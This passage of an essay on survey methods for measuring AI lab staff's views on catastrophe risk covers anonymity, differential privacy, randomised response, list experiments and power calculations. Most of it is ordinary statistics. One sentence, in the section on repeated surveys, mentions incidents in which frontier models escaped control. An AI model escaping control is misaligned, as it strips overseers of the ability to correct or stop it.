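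The digital version replaces the envelope with multiplication. The university publishes two numbers, say 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33.

1. Nora picks a secret code, 5, and a secret mask, 2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the university.
2. The university checks that she is an employee and signs by raising what she sent to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, and it sends her 28.
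3. Nora divides by her mask and gets 14, which is the signature for her code.
4. She later submits the pair 5 and 14 with her answers. The survey team checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature fits the code.

The university saw only 7 and 28. A different code with a different mask could also have produced the 7, so the university can't tell from its records that Nora submitted 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret number and forge signatures.

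Respondents could still be identified if the details are wrong. If the university used a different secret number for each person, it could trace every signature, so respondents need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same one. If Nora collects her signature at 2.00 and a response arrives at 2.04, the university could guess that the response is hers, so she should wait a few days before sending it. Most populations would have to take all of this on trust, but many lab staff could read the code and check it.

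A blind signature also doesn't hide Nora's participation from her employer. If she proves where she works by clicking a link in her work email, the message will sit on her employer's mail server. The team could get round this by sending a code to every work address it can find, whether or not the owner wants to take part. The employer's records will then show that everyone was sent a code, but they won't show that Nora used hers if she does so at home. However, someone with access to the mail server could use the codes to submit their own responses, so this method protects Nora's privacy better than it protects the survey data.

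A team that uses tokens or blind signatures can still learn something about who didn't reply. Murdoch and colleagues printed a short code on each veteran's form for his age group, years of service, branch and benefits. Each combination could apply to hundreds of thousands of veterans, so the researchers could compare respondents with non-respondents without identifying anyone. A survey of lab staff could do the same with one shared link for each lab. Murdoch and colleagues disguised their code as part of a return address, but a team surveying lab staff should tell them that the link identifies their lab, because an engineer who found a hidden code in it would probably tell colleagues.

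### How answers identify people

Even if nobody can trace the form, Nora's background details might still identify her. In a lab with 200 research staff, questions about team (5 options), grade (3), gender (2) and region (4) would give 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 possible combinations of answers, with an average of 1.7 people in each. If the staff were spread across these combinations at random, about 38 of the 200 would be alone in theirs. Real staff cluster, so a junior man in the largest team may share his combination with dozens of others, while a senior woman in a small overseas office is almost certainly alone in hers.

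The best way to protect respondents' anonymity is not to ask for their gender and region if the researchers don't need them to answer the research question. Splitting respondents only by team and grade gives 15 cells, with an average of about 13 people in each.

Researchers often set a minimum cell size, such as 5 or 10 people, and don't publish results for smaller groups. The right minimum depends on its purpose. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts to rate research areas from 1 to 5, collected the responses anonymously, and left out areas with two or fewer ratings. They chose that limit for statistical reasons, and it isn't high enough to hide individual answers. Three people rated the importance of research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and the average was 5.00, so all three must have chosen 5. Three ratings for tests of chemical, biological,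 radiological and nuclear capabilities averaged 4.67, so they add up to 14 and must be 5, 5 and 4.

The team recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers it cited for each area, so someone in the field could make a fair guess at who the three were. Nobody will lose a job over those ratings, but that would be worrying if the three had been asked whether their employer was reckless.

Raising the minimum group size for published results doesn't keep answers private when everyone in a group agrees. If all 12 members of a team put the risk at 10 per cent or more, publishing "100 per cent of 12" reveals what each of them thinks. Researchers can report such extreme results as "more than 80 per cent" of the team.

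Readers can also work out people's answers by subtracting one table from another, even when each table is safe alone. Suppose a report shows that 16 of the 40 people on a safety team put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The four managers are too small a group to report separately, so another table covers only the other 36 people, 12 of whom gave that answer. Subtracting shows that all four managers gave it too. To prevent this, the researchers have to check every table against the others, including tables from earlier rounds. If one person leaves the team between two surveys and everyone else gives the same answer as before, the change in the total reveals her answer.

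An answer can itself identify the respondent. Many people in the field have a favourite figure for p(doom) and mention it often. If Nora tells her colleagues that hers is 17 per cent, and only one row of the published data has that figure, they can read the rest of her answers, including her view of her manager. Publishing ranges instead of exact figures makes this much harder, and so does releasing each question's answers separately in a random order.

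Comment boxes are the riskiest part of the form because respondents can be recognised from what they write. A respondent might write that they stopped trusting the company's safety tests after the argument about the March launch. Everyone who was in that meeting will know that the comment came from one of six people, and the phrasing may reveal which one. Removing names and dates would leave the story intact. Lab staff also write a lot in public, so a reader could compare the style of a comment with their blog posts. Summaries are safer than quotations, but the form can include a box for permission to quote, since the team can't go back to an anonymous respondent and ask.

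A more general protection is to add small random errors, called noise, to the published numbers. Differential privacy gives this protection a mathematical guarantee. A procedure has a privacy parameter of ε (epsilon) if changing one person's answer can never make any published result more than *e*^ε times as likely, where *e* is about 2.72. A smaller ε means more privacy.

For a simple count, researchers can achieve this by adding a random number that is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they draw it from the Laplace distribution, the standard choice, then

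typical error = √2 / ε

At an ε of 0.5, the typical error is 2.8 people. Suppose a colleague knows how everyone on the team of 40 answered except Nora, and thinks it equally likely that she put the risk above or below 10 per cent. He could work out her answer from the exact count, but with the noisy count he could never be more than 62 per cent sure of it. Noise also makes it harder to infer answers by subtracting one table from another. The difference between the two tables about managers would still be around 4, but with a typical error of 4, so it would reveal little.

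The noise reduces accuracy, especially in small groups. An error of 2.8 people is 7 percentage points on a team of 40, nearly as much as the sampling error with 40 respondents drawn at random from a large population. Among 400 people, the same error is only 0.7 points. Publishing more tables with the same total privacy protection requires more noise in each, because the privacy parameters add up. If the researchers want to publish ten counts from the team of 40 and keep the total ε at 0.5, each count gets an ε of 0.05 and a typical error of 28 people, which makes the table useless.

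Noise therefore works well for one or two headline figures from a whole lab, but badly for comparisons of small teams. It also protects Nora only from readers, because the researchers add it after collecting the answers and still have her answer of 20 in their files.

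## Can techniques that hide each person's answer work with few respondents?

A respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent can hide that opinion in a survey by combining her answer with something only she knows, such as the roll of a die. The researchers can then estimate how many people share her view, but they can't tell whether she holds it, and a court that seized their files would learn little about her.

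Hiding each person's answer makes the results much less precise. In a survey of one lab, the extra noise will usually outweigh the benefit of more honest answers. Asking people what their colleagues think takes far fewer respondents, but it fails if the whole group is wrong about what its members think.

The examples below use one question: "Do you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more?" I call people "worried" if their honest answer is yes.

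### Randomised response

Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), had respondents spin a spinner where the interviewer couldn't see it. A ten-sided die works just as well:

1. Nora reads two statements. Statement A is "I put the chance at 10 per cent or more", and statement B is "I put the chance below 10 per cent".
2. She rolls the die in private. If it shows 1 to 7 she responds to A, and if it shows 8 to 10 she responds to B.
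3. She replies "yes" if that statement is true of her and "no" if it isn't. She never reveals the roll.

Nora is worried, so she says "yes" on a roll of 1 to 7. An unworried colleague says "yes" on a roll of 8 to 10, so Nora's "yes" doesn't prove that she is worried.

Let π be the share of people who are worried and *p* the chance that the die picks statement A, here 0.7. Worried people say "yes" with probability *p* and everyone else with probability 1 − *p*, so the share who say "yes" is

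λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

If 30 of 100 people are worried, about 42 will say "yes": 21 worried people who rolled 1 to 7, and 21 others who rolled 8 to 10. The researchers can count the yeses and they know *p*, so they can solve for π:

estimate of π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30

Dividing by 0.40 magnifies every accident. If five extra people happen to roll numbers that make them say "yes", the estimate rises by 12.5 points. The average of *n* yes-or-no replies has variance λ(1 − λ)/*n*, and dividing by 2*p* − 1 divides the variance by its square:

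variance of the estimate = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

With 100 respondents, the variance is 0.0152, so the standard error is about 12 percentage points. If all 100 answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 4.6 points. The technique would need about 725 respondents to match that.

A team can reduce the noise by making the device pick statement A more often, but then each "yes" reveals more about the person who gave it. The table assumes that 30 per cent of people are worried.

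| Chance that the device picks statement A | Standard error with 100 respondents | People needed to match 100 honest direct answers | Chance that someone who says "yes" is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a direct question) | 4.6 points | 100 | 100% |
| 90% | 5.9 points | 167 | 79% |
| 80% | 8.1 points | 312 | 63% |
| 70% | 12.3 points | 725 | 50% |
| 60% | 24.9 points | 2,957 | 39% |
| 50% | No estimate possible | No number is enough | 30% |

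Surveying everyone doesn't solve the problem. Warner showed that the variance is the sum of two parts, one from sampling and one from the device:

variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

If a lab has exactly 100 safety researchers and all of them take part, there is no sampling error, and honest answers to a direct question would give the exact share. The randomness used to hide each person's answer remains, and it alone gives a standard error of 11.5 percentage points.

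Randomised response is still worth using if a direct question would be biased enough. Warner considered a survey of 1,000 respondents in which 40 per cent of people belong to a minority and a tenth of that minority deny it when asked directly. With *p* at 0.7, the mean squared error of randomised response was 15 per cent lower than the direct question's. With 100 respondents, the same formulas make it about four times the direct question's. In the example with 30 worried people in 100, around two in five of the worried people would have to deny being worried before randomised response was more accurate on average.

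Small samples can also give impossible results. If only 10 per cent of people are worried, about one in six surveys of 100 people will produce a negative estimate. Warner noted that estimates could fall outside the possible range, but he was thinking of large samples, where this is rare.

These calculations assume that people follow the instructions and trust the device. Nora has good reason to use her own die, because a random number generator on the survey's web page could record what it showed her. She should also be wary of repeated questions, because each reply would reveal a little more about her. Warner suggested measuring a five-class income distribution with five separate randomised replies, and a team could do the same with ranges of p(doom).

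### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the die with a fact the researchers don't know. Nora reads two questions together:

- Do you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more?
- Is your mother's birthday in January or February?

She reports only whether her two answers are the same or different. "Different" could mean that she is worried and her mother was born in June, or that she isn't worried and her mother was born in January.

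About a sixth of mothers have a birthday in those two months. If 30 of 100 people are worried, roughly 63 will say "same", made up of 5 who answer yes to both questions and 58 who answer no to both. The estimate uses Warner's formula with 1/6 in place of *p*. Its standard error is about 7 points, so it takes roughly 250 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. That is fewer people than the die requires, but the protection is weaker, because someone who says "different" has a 68 per cent chance of being worried. A close friend who knows the respondent's mother's birthday could also work out her answer.

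Respondents need no equipment for the crosswise model, and neither reply sounds like a confession. In several experiments it also produced more admissions than direct questions did, which researchers took as evidence that respondents were answering more honestly.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, showed why that can be a mistake. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost everyone's true answer to both questions was no. When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received an organ, and 2 of 547 said they had had the disease. The crosswise model estimated the shares at 8 and 5 per cent.

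Those extra cases were false positives. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one. Without the organ and disease questions, the higher estimate would have looked like evidence that the technique worked.

Careless answers are one possible cause. Picking "same" or "different" at random pushes the estimate towards 50 per cent, and Schnapp notes in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* that random answers are frequent. If they were the only cause, an estimate of 8 per cent for a trait nobody has would mean that 16 per cent of people answered at random. In a lab where 5 per cent of staff put the risk at 50 per cent or more, the same share of random answers would raise the estimate to about 12 per cent. However, Höglinger and Diekmann found no single explanation and suspected a mixture of causes, including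 badly chosen birthday questions and people who rushed through the instructions.

A survey of lab staff could include a similar check, but it would need many respondents too. If 100 people were asked about a trait that none of them has, the crosswise estimate would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so a false positive rate of 8 per cent could easily go unnoticed.

### The list experiment

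In a list experiment, respondents count statements instead of answering a yes-or-no question. A team divides the staff at random into two groups and gives the first group a list such as this:

- I have reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I have worked at more than one AI company.
- I cycle to work.
- I own a dog.

One group gets a list of statements, and each person reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of the second group agree with the added statement.

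With 50 people in each group and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.39

or 39 percentage points. The estimate of 30 per cent would have a range from −9 to 69. Much of this noise comes from dogs and bicycles, and only half the respondents receive the statement that matters.

The list also fails to protect some people. If Nora reports that all five statements are true, the researchers know she is worried, and if a colleague reports zero, they know that colleague isn't. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's counts fall in the middle. They can also run two lists with different ordinary statements, adding the sensitive one to the first list for half the staff and to the second for the other half. Blair and colleagues report that using two lists this way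 halves the variance, which would cut the margin from 39 points to about 28. That is still too wide to distinguish a lab where hardly anyone is worried from one where half the staff are.

### A test against real votes

Researchers can rarely check these techniques against the truth. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro did so in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, using a 2011 Mississippi vote on a proposal to define life as beginning at conception. Many people seemed unwilling to admit that they had voted no. A poll the day before the vote found only 44 per cent opposed, but the proposal lost with nearly 58 per cent against.

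In 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly high, the team telephoned people listed in official records as having voted. There, 65.3 per cent had voted no, but only about 30 per cent of respondents said so when asked directly. The errors below are averages across the counties, calculated after the team dropped missing answers and weighted for who took part.

| Method | People asked | No usable answer | Error in the estimated "no" vote |
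|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | 24 points too low |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | 15 points too low |
| Randomised response | 943 | 13% | 4 points too high |

Randomised response did very well here, but it isn't clear why. The study used a different version from Warner's. Respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. Anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" therefore revealed a "no" vote, which was what people were reluctant to admit. The procedure may have reassured respondents more than it protected them, or mistakes may have cancelled out.

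People certainly made mistakes, as 65 per cent of those who answered a question about an earlier practice toss said it had been heads. Allowing for people who hadn't tossed a coin changed the estimate to about 55 per cent, 10 points too low but still closer than the direct question's estimate. The list experiment also failed a statistical check on its assumptions, so the study may not have tested it fairly.

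Lab staff would probably follow the procedure better than the Mississippi voters did. The excess of heads was a little smaller among people with degrees (61 per cent, compared with 67 among others), and machine learning researchers work with probabilities every day. But the team put its randomised question to 943 people, more than a survey of one lab's researchers is likely to get. It had also chosen a subject and counties where it expected people to lie.

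Even this comparison could hide errors that cancel in the total. Höglinger and Diekmann checked crosswise answers about school qualifications against what the same people had said earlier. Although 7 per cent of those without the trait in question appeared to have it, the overall share was about right because these false admissions offset false denials.

### How much bias is there to remove?

The amount of noise worth accepting depends on how far direct answers are from the truth. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases. Where researchers had expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates 3.5 points lower on average than list experiments, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several numbers in the original paper. Where they had expected exaggeration, the direct estimates were 12 points higher.

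The averages varied by subject. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points and overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14, but showed no clear sign of hiding racial or religious prejudice. Authoritarian governments may be the closest comparison to an employer, since both can punish people for what they say. But a lab can't imprison anyone, so I expect the bias among its staff to be smaller.

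By the corrected paper's calculations, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. Applying its formula to 100 respondents raises that threshold to about 18 points. Even the average bias for authoritarian governments is smaller than that, so in a small lab the direct question would usually be more accurate. Blair and colleagues found that 98 of the 264 list experiments were too small by this standard. Comparing teams is harder still, because even a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more.

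These averages don't rule out a large bias at a particular lab. They also depend on list experiments being accurate, which Blair and colleagues could not check for most topics. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only studies with a record of what each respondent had really done. In one, about 85 per cent of businesses in Uganda that had evaded tax denied it. But the review found that list experiments and randomised response sometimes failed to improve accuracy, because the procedures confused people or made the question seem more sensitive.

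If Nora fears her employer, a form that nobody can trace to her is a better option. Blair and colleagues point out that separating people from their answers can reduce bias without adding noise. Randomised response, however, still protects her if someone later works out which form was hers. That protection may justify using it in a survey across all the frontier labs. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error with Warner's method and a 70 per cent device falls to about 4 percentage points.

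### Asking about colleagues

A researcher may be more willing to report her colleagues' views than her own. A survey could ask, "What percentage of researchers at your lab put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more?"

Asking researchers to guess what share of their colleagues hold a view seems ideal for small samples, because each answer draws on what the respondent knows about many people. If 30 researchers' guesses have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average guess is 2.7 points. Asking the same 30 people for their own views would give a standard error of more than 8 points.

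But that precision measures only how closely the guesses agree, and under pluralistic ignorance they can all agree and still be wrong. If 60 of 100 researchers are worried but only 20 admit it at work, the survey will produce a precise estimate that is about 40 points too low, and asking more people won't correct it.

The method also assumes that people know the views of a representative mix of colleagues. A safety researcher who eats lunch with her team will probably overestimate the share of the whole company that is worried. People also tend to treat their own opinion as typical, so a guess of 60 per cent is some evidence that the person who made it is worried.

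A social-circle question avoids part of this by asking about people the respondent knows, such as the five colleagues she talks to most. Bursztyn and colleagues include such questions among the common remedies for social desirability bias. Respondents have to guess less, but sociable people appear in many circles, so they are counted several times. In a small team, the answers could also expose someone who never agreed to take part. If Nora reports that one of her three teammates is worried, the others may know who she means.

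Guesses about colleagues are therefore good evidence of what staff think is normal at their lab, which is worth knowing in itself. They can show how common a view is only if people talk about it freely, in which case a direct question would probably work too.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum tries to make honesty pay. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The researchers then reward her for an accurate prediction and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for the answer itself is

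score = log(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. If 40 per cent say they are worried and the prediction was 25, anyone who said "worried" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Anyone who said "not worried" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

Honest answers should score best because people use their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Nora, who is worried, might guess that 30 per cent of her colleagues are too, while an unworried colleague guesses 20. Nora therefore expects the average prediction to be below her own, so she expects "worried" to be more common than predicted and to give her a good score. By the same reasoning, the unworried colleague expects to score best by saying "not worried". The serum can therefore reward honesty in either direction, unlike methods that treat more admissions as better.

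John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, used incentives of this kind in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. The incentives increased admissions of questionable research practices, especially those that respondents considered least defensible. This survey is closer to a lab survey than most of the evidence on techniques that hide answers, because the respondents were researchers with professional reputations to protect. But employees of a single lab are much easier to identify than members of a discipline.

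John and colleagues also asked how common the practices were and how honestly other psychologists would answer. They used these judgments to infer upper and lower bounds, and for some practices the estimates approached 100 per cent. Such estimates can be very sensitive to the guesses about honesty. If 20 per cent of lab staff admit to being worried and their colleagues think half of worried people would admit it, the implied share who are worried is 40 per cent. If they think only a quarter would, it is 80 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nobody pretends to be worried, which may be false in a safety team.

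Bayesian truth serum can still reward honesty when researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. In the lab where 60 of 100 researchers are worried but everyone thinks 20 are, "worried" would score log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 if they all answered honestly, a large reward for the hidden view. But if the 40 who hide their worry at work also hid it in the survey, 20 per cent would say "worried", exactly as predicted, and both answers would score zero. Nora gains from honesty only if she expects her colleagues to be honest too.

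The theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the group and differs only in what they infer from their own opinions. Safety researchers and product engineers may start with very different beliefs about their lab. The theory also works best in large groups, because in a team of ten each person's answer moves the actual share by 10 percentage points and changes the score she is trying to predict.

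A $20 reward might persuade someone to think harder or admit something slightly embarrassing, but it won't make up for the risk of losing a job. For a small lab, I would leave out the scoring but keep the prediction question, which takes a few seconds to answer, and compare the predictions with people's anonymous answers about their own views.

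## Could an experiment show whether these remedies work on lab staff?

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from students, soldiers, voters and online panels. Nobody appears to have tested the remedies directly on frontier lab staff, although the design would be simple.

A survey team would recruit staff willing to do either a confidential interview or an anonymous web form, then randomly assign each person to one of the two. Both groups would get the same question, such as "Do you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more?" Random assignment spreads worried and unworried people about evenly across the groups, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the method is probably the cause.

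This design changes two things at once, because the form has no interviewer and isn't linked to Nora's name. If staff like her say "no" aloud and "yes" on the form, the team can't tell whether they were embarrassed in front of a person or worried that their answers would be kept under their names. A third group could fill in the same form through a link tied to their names. This would separate the two explanations, but the experiment would need 50% more people.

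AIWI already offers lab staff both a form and an interview, but respondents choose whether to book the interview. Those who do probably trust AIWI more or have more to say, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about how the method affects answers.

### What a gap would mean

Suppose 40 per cent of the interview group and 55 per cent of the form group say yes. The method evidently matters, but nobody knows the true share, so the result doesn't show which group answered sincerely. Deliberate exaggeration could produce the 55 per cent, but carelessness alone couldn't, because people who tick yes or no at random push the share towards 50.

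Fear and colleagues faced the same problem when British troops reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress on anonymous forms than on named ones. Either the named group under-reported their symptoms or the anonymous group exaggerated theirs. The researchers thought under-reporting was more plausible, because a soldier gains nothing by inventing symptoms on an anonymous form, but said that only a clinical follow-up or linked interviews could confirm it. Exaggeration is harder to dismiss with lab staff. An employee who wants governments to slow AI down has a reason to overstate the risk, and no clinical examination could reveal her real estimate.

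A survey method can produce more reports without making them more honest. Before a large survey of airline pilots about safety incidents, NASA compared postal forms with telephone interviews, as Connors, Mauro and Statler (2012) describe in *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)*. About 220 pilots answered by each method. Those on the telephone reported more incidents per hour flown and took 29 minutes instead of 17, which the team read as a sign of more careful recall. But a National Academies committee reviewed the full telephone survey and found that many of the reported counts were implausibly large.

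Some experiments can check answers against a known truth. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) compared what people said about cheating in online dice games with what they had done. Among the 6,505 participants, two versions of randomised response produced no less misreporting than direct questions. A lab survey could include one question with a known answer, such as whether the respondent signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" under her own name. That would be a weak check, because people have little reason to hide something they did in public.

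### How many people the test needs

The power of an experiment is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who say yes in the two groups, then

people per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For 40 against 55 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. Smaller gaps take many more:

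| Interview group | Form group | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 94 | 188 |
| 40% | 55% | 170 | 340 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,530 | 3,060 |

Bensinger's, Conjecture's and the safety summit's insider surveys had 126 answers between them, and few came from frontier labs. It may be possible to find 340 lab employees. By 28 July, 867 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name and another 267 anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But signing takes only a minute, and the list would still be a poor sampling frame.

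With 50 people per group, the experiment would have only a one in three chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. For 80 per cent power, the true gap would have to be about 27 points, for example if 40 per cent said yes in interviews and 67 per cent on the form. Social pressure probably produces a smaller gap in most cases, since Blair and colleagues found typical biases below 10 points. An observed gap would also have to be about 19 points or more to be statistically significant, so if the true gap is 15 points, every significant result will exaggerate it.

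Even 170 per group may be too few, because the formula leaves out differences between interviewers. If ten interviewers each do 17 interviews and differences between them account for 5 per cent of the variance in answers, power falls from 80 per cent to about 66 per cent.

### The nearest experiments

The closest match is a randomised trial at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes how researchers worked with the firm's human resources department to survey 2,245 workers by phone, whom they split at random into nine groups. For some groups, the survey used hard garbling, which automatically records a random subset of respondents as having complained, so a manager who saw a complaint beside a worker's name couldn't tell whether she had made it.

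When asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threatening behaviour. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues report that garbling raised these figures by 290, 271 and 45 per cent, which is between 4 and 5 percentage points in each case. In a later abstract of the paper, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues add that neither building rapport with the workers nor leaving out which team they belonged to increased reporting.

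Employees of a single company therefore reported more harassment when a "yes" could not incriminate them, but removing an identifying detail was not enough to make them do so. This is some evidence against relying on fewer background questions to make lab staff franker, though asking fewer still makes them harder to identify. However, harassment is an experience rather than an opinion, and a factory worker's position is very different from a machine learning researcher's. An increase of 4 or 5 points is also easier to detect when the starting figure is 2 per cent than when it is near 40 per cent, where detecting it would take about 3,000 people.

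Garbling loses less precision than rolling a die. Suppose the software records 20 per cent of lab staff as worried whatever they say. If 40 in 100 are worried, the software will record 52 as worried (20 plus 40 per cent of the other 80), and the researchers can work back to the true figure. They need about 163 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers, while Warner's method with a 70 per cent device would need about 647. But a recorded "not worried" is always genuine, so garbling doesn't protect a sceptic in a safety team.

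Most experiments on scientists have been too small to show whether these remedies work. In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* (2014), Roberts and St. John asked 187 British biologists about five kinds of misconduct, using a list experiment, the crosswise model and direct questions. Only about half finished each part. Everyone was supposed to answer by all three methods, so people weren't randomly assigned to a method. When asked directly, 29 per cent admitted adding undeserving co-authors to papers, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 69 per cent, a gap too big to put down to chance. But the list experiment also produced an impossible estimate of minus 32 per cent for taking someone else's idea.

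Roberts and St. John report standard errors of 1 point or less for the crosswise estimates in that study, but these numbers appear to be variances. Their own formula gives standard errors of about 8 or 9 points for the 98 people who answered. They treat three negative estimates as statistically below zero, but with the larger errors, none of the three is clearly below zero.

A review of misconduct surveys, *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, cites one that used randomised response for part of its sample. The technique did not increase replies or admissions. The review also found that scientists admitted less on posted forms than on forms handed to them, but it did not establish which method was more accurate.

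### Asking the same person twice

A team can use far fewer participants by asking each person both on the form and in an interview. Suppose that out of 100 staff, 18 say yes only on the form, 3 say yes only in the interview, and the rest give the same answer both times. The gap is again 15 points, but about 70 people are enough to detect it, because stable differences between people no longer add noise.

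*Mental health screening amongst police officers* used this approach, asking officers to complete the same questionnaire for their employer and, anonymously, for an independent organisation. They disclosed about three-quarters of their symptoms to the employer, and constables and senior constables disclosed less than 65 per cent. If junior lab staff hold back in the same way, that could partly explain Samuel Marks's observation that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned. The officers with the most symptoms also under-reported the most, but some of that would happen anyway, because people selected for a high score on one occasion tend to score lower on another.

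The main drawback is that the first answer can affect the second. If Nora tells an interviewer 5 on Monday, she may type 5 on Thursday to be consistent, or she may type a different number because an hour of conversation changed her mind. The team should therefore randomise the order, so that it can also compare first answers alone. With 70 people, that comparison would have only 35 per group.

Linking the two answers is also awkward. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention study in the US military, had participants build a code from answers to personal questions so that researchers could follow them anonymously over time. It cites match rates as high as 92.7 per cent. A code works for linking two anonymous forms, but if Nora gives hers to an interviewer who knows her name, her form is no longer anonymous. The form could instead ask both what she told the interviewer and what she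 thinks now, which would remove the need for a code, though she might misremember her earlier answer.

### Matching, pooling and repeating

Matching means pairing people from the same team and assigning one of each pair to the interview. In a lab where 70 per cent of the safety team and 30 per cent of an equally large product team are worried, matching would cut the number of participants needed from 340 to about 285. That reduction is modest, given that the researchers would have to record everyone's team.

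Pooling several labs makes it easier to recruit 340 people, but opposite effects at different labs can cancel out in the average, just as they can between teams. Showing that two labs differ in their response to the method takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

A team could also repeat the experiment each year. With 70 new people a year, it would have 350 after five years. Beliefs will change in that time, so the team should compare the groups within each year and then combine the yearly differences. For example, IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of national security professionals, closed on 15 July 2026. Its lead author said in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that incidents soon afterwards, in which frontier models escaped control, would have influenced the results.

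News can also change who is left to survey. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he called on other employees to follow his lead, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 staff are worried. If 10 of those 40 resigned and nobody replaced them, the worried share would fall from 40 to 33 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

The same problem can arise within one round. People can fill in a form the day it arrives, but interviews may take two months to schedule. If something alarming happens in the second week, most of the forms will be completed before it and most of the interviews will take place after it. The team should send out the forms at the same pace as the interviews.

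### When colleagues compare notes

An employee waiting to be interviewed may learn that a colleague filled in a form without giving his name. She may wonder why the researchers want hers, and become more guarded than she would have been if everyone were interviewed. The experiment would then exaggerate the difference between answers given in interviews and on anonymous forms. The colleague might instead forward her the link to his form, and she could end up in both groups unless each link works only once.

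Assigning whole teams to one method would reduce this, but it would require more people. If teams have ten members and a tenth of the variance in answers lies between teams, the experiment needs about 650 people instead of 340. An easier precaution is to reach people away from work. For *What physicians want to learn about sickness certification*, a Swedish survey, the national statistics agency handled the mailing and sent 96 per cent of the questionnaires to doctors' homes so that the doctors wouldn't fill them in among colleagues. The researchers received only anonymised data.

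Refusals are a more serious threat, because they can create a gap between the two methods even when everyone is honest. Suppose 55 per cent of staff are worried, and all of them would say so by either method. If worried staff are about half as likely as the others to agree to an interview, roughly 40 per cent of interviewees will say they are worried. The 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously may well be willing to fill in a form but not to talk to a stranger.

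NASA's trials show how much the survey method can affect participation. The response rate was 81 per cent for telephone interviews and 70 per cent for postal forms. The team later invited 1,000 pilots to complete a web version, without the follow-up mailings it had used before. Only 128 completed it, too few to compare with the telephone results.

Asking people to accept either method before assigning them reduces dropout, though some will still leave when they learn which one they have. The team should report how many did and calculate the worst case. If it assigns 170 people to interviews and 60 of the 150 who turn up are worried, the share is 40 per cent. If the 20 who dropped out were all worried too, the share would be 47 per cent, which would remove about half of a 15-point gap between the two methods.

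### Ethics review and the employer

A university team would need approval from an ethics board, which would want participants to know about both methods, the random assignment, and the possibility that a court could demand the interview records. The team can delete an interviewee's answers if she asks, but it can't tell which anonymous form belongs to whom, so the form has to warn people before they submit it that they can't withdraw their answers later. The troops in Iraq gave written consent, but signed sheets would create a list of lab staff who took part, so the board would have to accept a click as consent.

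An outside custodian can hold the sensitive records. *Use and timing of referral to specialized palliative care services* reports a survey of Belgian doctors about dying patients. A lawyer acted as intermediary between the doctors and the researchers so that nobody could link a questionnaire to a doctor or patient. A hospital ethics board, the doctors' national disciplinary board and the Belgian privacy commission approved the study.

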